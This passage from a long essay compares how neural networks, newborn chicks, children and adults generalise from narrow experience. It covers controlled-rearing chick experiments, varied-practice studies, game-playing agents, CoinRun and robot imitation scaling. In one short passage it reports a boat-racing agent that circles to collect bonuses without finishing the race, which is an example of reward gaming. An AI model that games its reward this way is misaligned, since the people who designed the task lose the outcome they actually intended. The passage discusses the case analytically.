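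Funke's caution seems justified, since the experiments covered only a few networks and one family of drawings. But comparison with other learners suggests that the data may not be entirely to blame. Children can pick out the odd one in a set after watching a single episode of Sesame Street, though by then they have spent years handling objects that match or don't match. Ducklings have had very little time to learn, yet Firestone points out that they can also tell same from different.

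## Newborn chicks raised in a virtual room

The comparison with an isolated child assumes that a living learner would also fail after an upbringing as narrow as a network's training. Cases of children who grew up in isolation can't show whether this is true, because they involve abuse or neglect, and nobody controlled or recorded what the children experienced. Hunger, injury or a disability from birth could explain their later difficulties equally well, and researchers can't ethically isolate a child to test the assumption.

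Researchers can raise some animals from birth in surroundings that the experimenter fixes completely, a method called controlled rearing. Justin Wood, Samantha Wood and colleagues do this with chickens. Wood and Wood (2015) explain in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* that newborn monkeys, rats and pigeons need a caregiver, who might teach them something about objects. A chick needs no parent and can explore straight away.

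The eggs incubate in darkness. After the chicks hatch, researchers wearing night-vision goggles carry each one to its own chamber, a box 66 centimetres long and 42 wide. Two opposite walls are computer screens, which show the only objects the chick ever sees. The food is grain because a heap of grain, unlike an object, doesn't keep a fixed shape.

The tests rely on imprinting, a chick's tendency to become attached to something it sees soon after hatching and stay near it. Once the critical period for imprinting has passed, the researchers show the familiar object on one wall and an unfamiliar one on the other, and software tracks where the chick spends its time. A chick that couldn't tell the objects apart would prefer the familiar one in about half the trials, so chance performance is 50%.

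### One object, seen from one side

*Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations* (Wood, 2013) used this method to test whether chicks recognise an object from new angles. Each of the 35 chicks spent its first week with a single object that turned back and forth through 60 degrees, according to *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024). In the second week, each chick had a 20-minute test every hour, 168 tests in all. The tests showed the familiar object from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new. The chicks recognised it in all 12, even when the new angle changed the image more than switching to the other object in the experiment would have.

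In 2015, Wood and Wood raised ten chicks in a much poorer visual environment. In their first week, the chicks saw only three still images of an object, 15 degrees apart, which changed abruptly once a second. They still preferred that object in 59% of trials across 27 viewpoint ranges. Simple picture-matching can't explain this modest success, because the researchers always showed the unfamiliar object from the front, where it looked most like the images from the first week. A chick that matched pictures would have gone to the wrong screen.

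These results are evidence against the assumption that any learner with such a narrow upbringing would fail. But recognising a familiar object from a new angle is a smaller step than going from a closed room to a baseball field. The chick only has to walk towards the object, whereas the child has to adjust a skilled movement.

### Networks in a copy of the chamber

The chicks' success would reveal a weakness in networks only if networks failed after training on the same visual experience. To test this, Pandey, Lee and colleagues built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. A simulated chick walked to random places and moved its head while a camera on its head recorded ten small pictures a second. The researchers then trained networks from scratch on these pictures, without labels.

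Some of the networks learned from the order of the pictures. If $z_t$ is the list of numbers a network produces for picture $t$, the loss is

$$\ell_t = -\log\frac{e^{s(z_t,z_{t+1})/\tau}+e^{s(z_t,z_{t+2})/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq t}e^{s(z_t,z_k)/\tau}}$$

Here $s$ measures how similar two lists are, and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 0.5. The top of the fraction covers the next two pictures, and the bottom covers every picture in the batch except picture $t$. If there are four such pictures, including the next two, and all are equally similar to picture $t$, the loss is 0.69. If the next two instead have a similarity of 1 and the other two a similarity of 0, the loss is 0.13. Training therefore makes the network treat successive pictures alike. Because the object turns slowly, these pictures show it from slightly different angles.

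Other networks learned to treat altered copies of the same picture alike, such as a blurred copy and a recoloured one. The table shows how well a simple classifier could identify the object from each network's output before and after training. The classifier was tested on views it had not seen.

| Convolutional network | Learned from | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | Successive pictures | 52.5% | 77.2% |
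| 10 layers | Altered copies | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | Altered copies | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The largest network scored 76.1% with random weights, so most of its accuracy came from its structure. The smallest started near chance and gained nearly all of its ability from training on data from the chamber.

Vision transformers have less built-in spatial structure than convolutional networks. They divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to attend to, and engineers often think they need far more data than an animal does. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained vision transformers on 80,000 pictures from the virtual chamber. The transformers matched the chicks, although a convolutional network with the same kind of time-based training did 7.3% better.

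The networks had an advantage over the chicks because their classifier learned from labelled pictures of both objects. In the main tests, the researchers trained the classifier on 11 of the 12 ranges of view and tested it on the twelfth. The chicks received no labels and did not see the unfamiliar object before the tests began. When the classifier was trained on only one range of view, the transformers still performed on a par with the chicks, but that training also used labelled pictures of both objects.

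Pandey and colleagues also ran a fairer test without labels. They trained a decoder to reconstruct pictures of the familiar object from the transformer's output. They counted a test as correct if the decoder then reconstructed the familiar object with less error than the unfamiliar one. This happened in 62.1% of tests, clearly above chance but much less impressive than the scores with labels.

The chicks had an advantage too, because they probably saw many more pictures than the networks. If a visual system learns from a new picture every tenth of a second, and a chick sleeps half the time, it gets about 430,000 pictures on its first day. At that rate, the networks' 80,000 pictures amount to just over two waking hours. A room with one object still provides a great deal of variety in distance, angle and position.

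That may be why more varied training footage made so little difference. In the 2024 study, Pandey and colleagues trained another set of networks on footage from head-mounted cameras worn by adults during everyday activities. Some of these networks did better than those trained on footage from the chamber, some did worse and some did about the same. The test pictures all came from the chamber, which may have put the networks trained on everyday footage at a disadvantage. Even so, footage of one object from many positions was enough for this task, and footage of thousands of other objects added little.

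### One object on one background

Networks did much worse when the object had a patterned background. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) took its benchmark from an experiment in which 35 chicks spent their first days with one object turning in front of one background picture. The object and its background always appeared together, as in a collection of photographs where every cow stands on grass.

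In the tests, the chicks then saw the familiar object and an unfamiliar one on familiar and new backgrounds. In some trials, the unfamiliar object appeared on the familiar background and the familiar object on a new background, so a chick that had imprinted on the background would have gone to the wrong wall. The chicks scored well above 50% with every combination, and also when the object was rotated by 30 or 60 degrees.

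Garimella and colleagues then raised artificial agents under the same conditions in a virtual chamber. Unlike the networks in the previous experiments, these agents moved around and chose where to look. They learned by reinforcement, with a reward equal to the share of their view that the object filled. The researchers trained each agent for a million steps and then froze its weights, much as a chick stops learning about its object when the critical period ends.

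The agents learned to approach the familiar object, but they failed the test with new backgrounds. They performed at chance whether both objects stood on the familiar background or both stood on new ones. The researchers tried larger networks, a network with short-term memory, and ten times as much training, but the agents still relied on the background.

The researchers also tried a filter, modelled on the retina, that responds to changes in brightness from one moment to the next. It should make a moving object stand out from a still background, which may be how young animals learn to separate the two. The filter did not help either, possibly because an agent's own movements also change the background in its view.

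In training, the agents earned the same reward for going towards the object as for going towards the background, just as agents in Breakout earned the same reward for reading the paddle's height as for memorising it. Training therefore gave them no reason to prefer the object. It gave the chicks no reason either, but they still preferred it, so the difference must come from what the chicks and the agents each started with.

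Agents also failed when Garimella and colleagues gave them vision networks, including DINOv2, that other researchers had trained on large collections of images. Parts of these networks did separate the object from the background, so Garimella and colleagues suspect that the agents had useful visual features but didn't learn which ones to use. This seems likely, because the agents still had to learn what to approach inside the chamber, where the background worked just as well as the object.

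The chicks' success is therefore evidence that the learner matters as well as the data. It is weaker evidence that networks in general can't do what the chicks did, since all these agents learned from one kind of reward. A real chick also gets hungry, thirsty and cold, and Garimella and colleagues acknowledge that such needs probably affect what it learns.

### Objects that disappear behind screens

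People expect an object to still be there after it goes behind something, which psychologists call object permanence. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) tested whether chicks need to see objects disappear and return before they expect this too. For four days, eight chicks lived with a virtual object that moved around an otherwise empty room, so nothing ever hid it.

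In the tests, two screens rose from the floor, and the object moved behind one of them and stayed there for two minutes. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen. In a harder version, a screen slid across to cover the object and then returned to its place with the object behind it. Seven of the eight chicks chose correctly in the first minute. The chicks' preference weakened during the second minute in both versions.

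The researchers then raised eight more chicks with objects that repeatedly went behind screens. For four of them, the object always reappeared from behind the same screen. For the other four, it always reappeared from behind the opposite screen, as if it had teleported. The second group saw thousands of these events, but when the screens stayed up in the tests, they still went to the screen the object had gone behind.

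A learner that only adapted to its training data would have gone to the opposite screen, because the object's location was equally predictable in both worlds. Wood and colleagues infer that object permanence develops before hatching and that contrary experience doesn't easily change it. They call it an inductive bias, since it gave the chicks a correct answer they had never seen and kept them from learning a rule that was true in their world. Weight sharing helped and limited the digit-copying network in the same way.

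The results of the experiment with teleporting objects may have a simpler explanation. A chick could pass by going to the last place it saw the object, whether or not it expected the object to be there. That rule doesn't explain the results of the harder version of the first experiment, where the object was last visible in the middle of the room, but following the screen that covered the object would explain them. The chicks also had little to gain from learning where the object would reappear, because it came back within half a minute whatever they did. Only four chicks grew up with teleporting objects, although each went through more than a thousand test trials.

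If the inference is right, chicks start with something that the video networks lacked and even PLATO had to learn from films of moving objects.

### Upbringings that make chicks fail

Chicks do fail after some upbringings. Wood (2016), in *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition*, found that chicks learned to recognise objects that changed smoothly over time, but recognised them less well when the changes were not smooth. According to Pandey and colleagues, chicks raised with objects that moved non-smoothly failed simple tests of colour and shape, and did not recognise their object from new angles or at new speeds. When an object moved too fast, the chicks learned a shape distorted in the direction of movement.

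These failures support the comparison with an isolated child, because the chicks had the same kind of brain as the successful ones and differed mainly in what they saw. The failures also make sense if chicks learn as the time-based networks do, by linking views that follow each other closely, since linking views that jump about teaches much less about the object. But abrupt change doesn't always prevent recognition, since the chicks that saw three alternating images did slightly better than chance. Pandey and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether networks and chicks fail under the same range of conditions.

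The surface of an object matters as well. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (Wood and Wood, 2024) compared 11 chicks raised with a shaded object and 12 raised with a moving line drawing of the same kind of object. All 11 chicks raised with the shaded object recognised it from new angles. The line-drawing group scored at about chance, despite more than 100 hours with the drawing, and only four of the 12 individually did better than chance. Ten other chicks also failed, although their drawing turned through a full circle and gave them six times as many views.

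Wood and Wood cite experiments in which pigeons recognised line drawings of rotated objects, and chimpanzees recognised drawings too. Those animals had spent months or years among real objects. The chicks' failure therefore looks like the result of limited visual experience, although the animals also differed in species and age.

However, the chicks raised on drawings did worse than the others at every angle, including the familiar one. They had hardly learned the object, whereas the isolated child hits the target nearly every time and fails only outside the room. The chicks raised with non-smooth motion are a better parallel in that they failed to recognise their object from new angles, but they also had trouble with simple colours and shapes.

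### What a chick has before it hatches

One objection to all these comparisons is that evolution shaped the chick's brain, while the network starts with random weights. In 2013, Wood concluded that newborn brains come with powerful machinery for recognising objects from any angle. Pandey and colleagues, who include Wood, now think this conclusion went too far. Since their networks learned the task from the chamber alone, they argue that a chick needs only a general ability to learn from how its view changes over time.

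The networks' success shows that a learner can do this task without inborn knowledge of objects, but not that chicks lack such knowledge. Pandey and colleagues found that most time-based networks did well and badly at the same angles as the chicks, which is some evidence that the networks and chicks learn in similar ways. But some views may be harder for any learner, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know how closely the two methods correspond. The results with new backgrounds and hidden objects are also hard to explain by general learning inside the chamber.

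Besides evolution and learning, a bias could come from activity in a chick's visual system before it hatches. Waves of activity spread across the retina before birth or hatching, even in complete darkness. Each wave is a compact patch that moves along a continuous path, as an object does. Developing brains also strengthen connections between cells that fire close together in time. In simulations, networks that combined these two processes developed tendencies that helped with visual tasks. Wood and colleagues suggest that object permanence could begin this way, and that critical periods then make it hard to change.

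On this account, a newly hatched chick resembles a pretrained network more than an untrained one. Its inborn structure would produce training data, and the chick would learn from them before hatching. None of these experiments tested that directly, since nobody changed the chicks' retinal waves or trained the networks on simulated ones. Pandey and colleagues propose training networks on simulated waves as future work.

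It is also uncertain how far the results apply to children. Birds and mammals process what they see with similar brain circuits, though the circuits are arranged differently. But a chick walks on its first day, while a human baby takes about a year, and an animal that has to look after itself so early may need more inborn abilities. Wood and colleagues say it is not yet known whether animals that mature more slowly have an equally rigid sense of object permanence.

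Another objection is that the simulated views differ from what the chicks saw. The simulated chick in the recognition experiments kept the object in the centre of its view as it walked and never saw its own feet or wings. The networks also received their pictures passively, while a real chick chooses where to look. Pandey and colleagues suggest linking the virtual camera to a real chick's head movements, which would bring the pictures closer to what the chick sees. Passive viewing can't fully explain the networks' failures, though, because Garimella and colleagues' agents chose their own movements and still followed the background.

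## What people carry over from practice and earlier experience

Researchers can't raise a child in a closed room, but they can have people practise a skill under narrow conditions and then change the conditions. In the experiment closest to the child with the stick, Catalano and Kleiner (1984) lit a row of bulbs one after another at a steady rate, and people tried to press a button just as the last one came on. According to Gorman's doctoral dissertation, which reviews this research, some people practised at a single speed of 5, 7, 9 or 11 miles per hour, while others practised at all four. Each person then took a test at 1, 3, 13 or 15 miles per hour.

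Someone who had only memorised a delay at 5 miles per hour would wait three times as long as they should at 15. People did get worse as the test speed moved away from the speeds they had practised, so narrow practice limited them, as the isolated-child comparison predicts. Those with varied practice got worse more slowly. Catalano and Kleiner concluded that varied practice helped people transfer the skill to new speeds, but part of the advantage could be that the varied group was tested closer to speeds it had practised. It had practised at both 5 and 11 miles per hour, so its test speeds were never more than 4 miles per hour from a familiar one. For a person who had practised only at 11 and was tested at 1, the difference was 10.

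### Throwing from two distances

A better-known experiment, reported in *Specific and varied practice of motor skill* (Kerr and Booth, 1978), involved 64 children in a 12-week physical education programme. Some of the 8-year-olds practised throwing at a target 3 feet away, the distance used in the final test, while the others practised at 2 and 4 feet. For the 12-year-olds, each distance was a foot longer.

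According to Gorman, the children threw beanbags blindfolded and looked between practice throws to see where the bags had landed. Some practised at various distances but never at the test distance, while the others practised only at the test distance. The children with varied practice did better on the test in both age groups, and their advantage was larger among the 8-year-olds.

Kerr and Booth were testing Richard Schmidt's 1975 schema theory. In this theory, according to the review *Variability of Practice, Information Processing, and Decision Making* (2021), a person stores one general programme for a class of movements, such as underhand throws, and learns a rule for setting its adjustable parts, such as the force. Suppose a throw of 3 feet takes 6 units of force. "Twice the distance", "the distance plus three" and "always six" all fit. If 2 feet takes 4 units and 4 feet takes 8, only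 the first rule fits, and it also gives the right force at 3 feet. This explains how the varied group could catch up at 3 feet, but it doesn't really explain why that group should do better there.

Later experiments have mostly found that varied practice helps at new distances, but their results differ on whether it also helps on the task the narrow group practised. Gorman describes a 1995 experiment in which Green and colleagues gave some people 128 practice trials with a tennis racket and others 32 trials with each of four kinds of racket. The second group was better even with the tennis racket. But in 2018, when Willey and Liu ran a near-repeat of the beanbag experiment with adults, the group that had practised at 5 and 9 feet had no advantage at 7 feet, where the other group had practised. It was better only at distances new to both groups. These adults threw 60 times in each of 20 sessions,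 and perhaps that much repetition makes up for a lack of variety.

Gorman and Goldstone (2022), in *An instance-based model account of the benefits of varied practice*, moved the task online. Students used a mouse to throw a ball over a barrier at a target on the screen. In the first experiment, the varied group missed by less than the constant group, both at a new position (197 units against 249) and at the position where the constant group had practiced (167 against 207). The second experiment had six constant groups, each practicing at a different position. Varied practice was better overall, but its advantage at the positions where the constant groups had practiced could have been due to chance (p = 0.079). In each experiment, Gorman and Goldstone excluded about a third of the students, mostly for very poor throwing or for not trying.

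They also worked out how much of the benefit could come from closeness alone. Their model assumes that people store every practice throw and rely on the ones most similar to what they now need:

$$S = \sum_i \sum_j e^{-c\,d_{ij}^2}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the difference in speed and direction between practice throw $i$ and a throw $j$ that would hit the target from the test position. The constant $c$ determines how quickly a practice throw becomes less useful as this difference grows.

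The same curve applies to positions on the screen. One person practises at 600, another splits practice equally between 400 and 800, and both are tested at 850. Both practise an average of 250 units from the test position. With $c = 1/200^2$, however, an average practice throw is worth 0.21 to the first person and 0.47 to the second, because half of the second person's throws came from only 50 units away. An experimenter who matched the groups by average distance would therefore have given the varied group an advantage.

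This head start was too small to explain the results. The model matched them only when Gorman and Goldstone gave the varied group a smaller $c$, so that each stored throw applied to a wider range of new throws. On this account, people copy from nearby examples, much as Kang's video networks seem to, but variety changes how widely they apply each example. Part of what looks like a person's inductive bias would then come from practice.

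### How little the narrow practice cost

The second experiment also lets us compare people who had practised at a position with people who had practised only elsewhere, because everyone threw from all six positions in the test. This comparison matters more for the isolated child. The table gives the average miss at the four positions that were new to the varied group.

| Test position | Practised only here | Practised only at one other position | Practised at 500 and 800 |
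|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 109 | 99 | 84 |
| 625 | 205 | 213 | 184 |
| 675 | 236 | 233 | 206 |
| 900 | 324 | 347 | 290 |

People who practised 140 throws from one spot then threw about as well from a second spot as people who had made all 140 throws from the second spot. The largest penalty for practising elsewhere was 7%. Some of their success at the new spot could come from learning during the test, which had 30 throws from each position with feedback after every throw. Even so, they did far better than the child in the comparison, who is hopeless on the baseball field. In another set of throwing experiments, Gorman found that people with constant practice could extrapolate to new regions of the task, and that varied practice sometimes did harm.

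Other studies have found no benefit from varied practice. In *The effect of enhanced variability after performance stabilization through constant practice* (2022), 32 adults used a joystick in their weaker hand to throw a virtual ball at a target that moved from side to side, and varied practice was no better than constant practice. *Relationship between skill training and skill transfer*, a study of a two-handed task, reports evidence against the expected link between varied training and wider transfer. *Applying different levels of practice variability for motor learning: More is not better* (2024) compared constant practice with three amounts of variety in 65 people, on the hypothesis that a moderate amount would work best.

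Variety and quantity are also easy to confuse, as they were in Kang's films. In 1968, Posner and Keele taught people to sort patterns of dots, and those who trained on more heavily distorted patterns did better on new distorted ones. But everyone trained until they reached a set standard, so the people with the harder patterns tended to get more training. Hu and Nosofsky (2024) gave their two groups the same number of trials and found the opposite, though they also used less recognisable patterns.

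The largest body of evidence concerns the order of practice. *The effect of contextual interference on transfer in motor learning* (2024) combined 34 studies that compared practising several versions of a task in random order with practising them in blocks. Random order improved performance on new versions by 0.55 standard deviations overall and by 0.75 in laboratory studies. In under-18s the improvement was only 0.12, which is hard to reconcile with Kerr and Booth's finding that the youngest gained most from varied practice, although varied practice isn't the same as random order.

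None of these people resembled the isolated child. The students had been throwing things and using computer mice for years, and even an 8-year-old has thrown many objects. The experiments narrowed their experience for only an hour or a few weeks of otherwise ordinary lives.

### Babies at the edge of a gap

Babies have had less time to collect experience, and they sometimes fail in a way that looks much more like a network's failure. Karen Adolph (2000) tested nine-month-olds at the edge of a gap in the surface that supported them, with something to reach for on the far side. Each baby took the test sitting, which it had done for some time, and crawling, which was newer. The babies refused to reach across gaps that were too wide for them when they were sitting, but when they were crawling they tried to reach across risky gaps and fell in.

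If the babies had learned that gaps are dangerous, they would have avoided them in both postures. Adolph concluded that they had learned something specific to sitting, which was how far they could lean over a gap of a given size before losing their balance. Crawling has different limits, and the babies had to learn those separately.

This supports the comparison, since the babies failed to carry their caution over to an adjacent task that used the same eyes, arms and gap. But they also lacked information. Sitting doesn't teach a baby how far it can reach on hands and knees, so part of the failure resembles the child's ignorance of the rules of baseball.

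### A video game without familiar objects

Adults seem to get around such problems by using what they already know. One way to measure how much this helps is to make that knowledge useless, as Dubey and colleagues did in 2018 with a typical platform game, in which a small figure climbs ladders, jumps over spikes and collects a key to open a door. People who had never seen the game finished the original version in under two minutes.

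The researchers then changed how the game looked. They drew meaningful objects as plain blocks, so a key no longer looked like a key. In another version, they scattered distracting blocks so the objects no longer stood out. In another, they covered the background with textures that hid which surfaces could bear weight. They also made things that worked alike look different, and rotated the whole game 90 degrees so "down" pointed sideways.

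Most of these changes, made one at a time, slowed people down considerably. When Dubey and colleagues masked the main clues about objects all at once, the average time rose to more than 20 minutes. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising which moves worked. The knowledge that mattered most was the very general expectation that a scene contains distinct objects worth investigating and that things which look the same behave the same.

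To check whether the altered game was simply harder, the researchers trained a reinforcement-learning agent on a smaller, related game. Its progress hardly changed when they removed the objects' meaning, their prominence or the clues to how objects could be used, presumably because the agent had never used that knowledge. But it learned more slowly when similar things stopped looking similar. So most of the changes made the game harder mainly for learners who already knew something about ladders and keys.

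Even in the most disguised versions, people had an advantage over an untrained network because they could still see edges and movement, work the controls, and assume that things continue to exist and that actions have effects. The experiment therefore gives a lower limit on how much earlier knowledge helps. It also does not show where that knowledge came from. People have to learn what a key is for, but the chicks that looked for hidden objects may have hatched with something like the expectation that objects persist.

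### Learning to drive

A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies train self-driving systems for years on data from billions of miles of driving. People often cite this contrast as proof that neural networks are very poor learners.

The usual reply is that driving lessons are only the last stage of the teenager's training. At 16 waking hours a day, an 18-year-old has been awake for about 105,000 hours, so 40 hours of lessons make up less than one part in 2,500. The teenager spent the rest seeing, moving, judging distances, riding in cars and learning what other people are likely to do. In machine learning terms, this is very long pretraining followed by brief fine-tuning. A network that starts from random weights has to learn to see and to drive at the same time. On this view, much of the gap disappears when both learners start with comparable experience. The main evidence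 is that a pretrained language model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example.

Steven Byrnes thinks that the brain learns from much less data than current networks do, but he accepts that comparing a teenager's driving lessons with a self-driving company's data is unfair. He argues that the teenager would still do better in a fair comparison, in which a learning method got the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He says that no general learning method now known would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he reasons, somebody would have used it, since that would be far easier than what the self-driving companies have had to do.

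One of his opponents answers that what is missing may mostly be size. He gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing system, with some ordinary improvements to its training, could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. It would need more than a thousand times the memory of the computers in today's Teslas, which would explain why nobody has put one in a car. But two years is far more than 30 hours, and he agrees that some ideas are still missing. The two therefore largely agree that nobody can yet train a network the way one trains a teenager.

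The system he means is EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024. It learns to predict how a game will respond to its moves, uses the predictions to try out moves before making them, and keeps learning from its old games. After about two hours of play per game on a standard set of Atari games, its median score was 1.29 on a scale where 1 is the human baseline. It still does badly at long games where points are rare, and knowing about keys and doors helps most in those games.

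Whether two hours is the right figure depends on what counts as experience. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and similar games by playing some 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and played the rest "in its head", he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. A person who replays a chess game mentally has to stop attending to the world for a while, so the replay takes the place of other experience and can't multiply the person's total the way it does a computer's.

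### How much has a person seen?

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Buckner (2021) thinks that critics badly undercount the training examples humans receive. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so an infant who handles a new toy for ten minutes gets at least 6,000 views of it. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming, sometimes in new combinations. Rats, for instance, mentally explore maze routes they have never taken. Buckner suggests counting the ten minutes with the toy as tens of thousands of examples, though we would ordinarily count them as one. At ten images a second, the 18-year-old driver has seen nearly 4 billion images.

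Gwern's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026) dismisses this way of counting. Most of what the eyes take in is nearly identical to what they took in a moment before, as when someone sits looking at a screen, so the number of images is a poor measure of how much there was to learn. People born deaf or blind receive far less sensory input than usual, yet their general reasoning is often normal. Byrnes makes the same argument and extends it to people who are both deaf and blind.

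The second point is strong evidence against explaining human ability by the amount of sensation, but much weaker evidence against explaining it by experience, because a blind child still handles objects, walks into furniture and talks to people. Near-identical pictures can also be useful, since the time-based networks in the chick experiments learned to recognise an object from them.

Children also choose what to look at, while most networks train on whatever data their designers supply. In theory, a learner that picks its own examples can learn from far fewer. But Gwern notes that children watch the same video hundreds of times, and that their exploration of a new game looks largely random. This suggests that children aren't ideal investigators, though they may be learning something from the repetition that adults can't see.

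### The inborn head start

Perhaps networks need so much more data because they lack what evolution has built into people. On this view, evolution pretrained people over hundreds of millions of years, and a network without that built-in structure could not catch up through any amount of childhood experience. People can learn to recognise and draw an unfamiliar handwritten character after seeing it once. Lake and colleagues built a program that does something similar, but they programmed a good deal of knowledge about characters into it. Buckner complains that they sometimes decline to say where people get such knowledge and sometimes credit innate mechanisms. He thinks the genome has room only for general principles of wiring. People who learn a new character from one example have already had uncounted practice with thousands of others outside the laboratory.

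The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can hold two bits, so it can hold 6 billion bits in total, or 750 megabytes. Only a fraction of that concerns the brain, which has very roughly 100 trillion connections. Even if the whole genome described the brain, it would hold only about one bit for every 16,000 connections, so evolution can't have set each connection individually.

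But a useful bias can be very short. The instruction "use the same weights at every position" takes one line, and it was enough to solve Marcus's digit-copying task. A tendency to follow moving objects, or to expect them to persist, might need no more room in the genome. Tsividis and colleagues (2021) gave a program general assumptions about objects, physics, other agents and goals, and it learned Atari-style games nearly as fast as people do. Assumptions of this kind therefore probably account for much of the human advantage in games. The result doesn't show whether people inherit them or acquire them in the first years of life, because the program got them from its designers.

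Gwern doubts that the brain has any special design to discover. The human brain looks much like an enlarged version of other primates' brains, and none of the learning rules that biologists have proposed for it works better than the usual way of training neural networks. He suspects the important difference between brains and these networks is size. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has over 100 billion weights, roughly a thousandth of the number of connections in a brain, and larger networks generally learn more from each example.

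He proposes reversing the current approach, though he calls the idea speculative. Companies now train networks of moderate size on as much text as they can get. He would train an enormous network for relatively few steps, on a small, varied and carefully filtered set of examples, with a very high learning rate. The resulting large updates should keep the weights from settling into a solution that merely memorises the examples. The network would do badly for most of its training and then, if he is right, be catapulted into a solution that generalises as people do. Like people, it would also remember very little of its data.

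One could test the idea by training a model with several trillion weights in this way and giving it arithmetic and small pictures designed to mislead it. Without such a test, there is little reason to believe or disbelieve the catapult. But the digit-copying network does show how heavily the proposal depends on varied training data. Its idle weight had a slope of zero, so neither larger steps nor a larger network would have taught it to copy a final 1.

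### Tests that people would also fail

Buckner's complaint about counting is part of a wider charge that critics of networks compare them with an idealised person. He calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which combines taking human behaviour as the standard with exaggerating how good it is. Psychologists made the same mistake with apes. In some experiments, a child sat on a parent's lap and dealt with other people, while a chimpanzee sat behind plexiglass and dealt with a different species. When the chimpanzee did worse, researchers attributed the result to its mind rather than to these unequal conditions.

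Buckner also answers the charge that networks cheat by comparing them with people. An agent in a boat-racing game learned to turn in circles and collect bonuses without finishing the race, and critics took this as a sign that it had understood nothing. Buckner points to players of *Fallout 4*, some of whom spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues of a baseball player because each one earned a few experience points. Nobody concludes that these players can't understand games, and the designers respond by fixing the reward.

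A person trying to score points in Kangaroo might also punch monkeys, so it is fair to defend the agents that did this. But that defence doesn't explain why the agents' performance collapsed when the monkeys were gone, while people's did not. The statue-builders could presumably also have gone back to playing the game.

At the start of his paper, Buckner sets aside the complaint that what networks learn transfers poorly to radically different tasks, calling it an open empirical question. He argues that comparisons of how much training people and networks need to reach a given level of skill fail to count all the practice and experience people have had. Counting it can explain why people still hit the ball in Breakout when the paddle turns red. But the agent still fails where people don't, and a red paddle hardly makes the task radically different.

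## Experiments that make the training more varied

If Breakout agents fail because their training is narrow, the same kind of network should do better after more varied training. A clean test changes only the variety and keeps the learner and the amount of training fixed. Kang's video experiments fell slightly short of this because the amount of training grew along with its variety. Experiments with games, robots and simple equations come closer.

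### More levels of one game

CoinRun is a platform game designed for this kind of test. The player starts at the far left of a level, gets past obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right. A program generates as many levels as researchers want. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps and then played levels it had not seen before. The table gives the percentage of levels completed by agents with a small network and agents with a deeper one.

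| Training levels | Small network: old levels | Small network: new levels | Deeper network: old levels | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

Increasing the variety of training levels, without training for longer, nearly eliminated the performance gap between training levels and new ones. The choice of network also mattered. The deeper network had no advantage on new levels after training on 100 levels, but was ahead by about 18 percentage points after training on 4,000. Someone who compared the two networks using only 100 training levels would have wrongly concluded that they generalise equally well.

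Agents can need a very large number of training levels to do well on new ones. In a maze game from the same study, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 68% of new ones, and it took 64,000 mazes to raise that to 98%. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with 16 games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on new levels as on those they had trained on.

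The 2019 study also included an experiment that resembled the closed room. The agent always met the levels in the same order and returned to the first one whenever it failed. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that it had learned almost nothing that applied to other levels. Atari agents usually train in roughly this way, which makes their failure in altered versions of Breakout less surprising.

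However, CoinRun's new levels come from the same generator as the old ones. In the earlier notation, the extra levels shrink $R_P(f) - \hat{L}(f)$, the added error on new samples, but the experiment doesn't measure $R_Q(f)$, the error on a different distribution. The coin is at the far right in every level, so an agent that has learned to survive and keep running right gets as much reward as one that has learned to look for the coin, whether it trains on 100 levels or two million. If somebody moved the coin, we couldn't predict from the agent's success on those levels which way it would go.

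### More rooms for robots

Real rooms are a harder test because they vary in ways nobody designed. Robots often learn by imitation, where a network trains on recordings of people doing a task and learns to produce the same movements. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), researchers at Tsinghua University and two other Chinese institutes recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and tested the networks trained on them in more than 15,000 robot trials.

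The main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its mat. Adding rooms and objects helped far more than adding demonstrations in the same rooms. With a different object in each room, performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per room, or about 400 in total for 8 rooms and 1,600 for 32.

The researchers then collected 50 demonstrations in each of 32 rooms for two other tasks, which took four people one afternoon. In eight new rooms with new objects, the robot folded towels in 87.5% of trials and unplugged a charger in 90%. Success rates on the original tasks were 85% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse.

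The last few errors are expensive to remove. If $S$ is the robot's score, with a maximum of 1, and $X$ is the number of room-and-object pairs, the results roughly follow a power law:

$$1 - S \approx \beta X^{\alpha}$$

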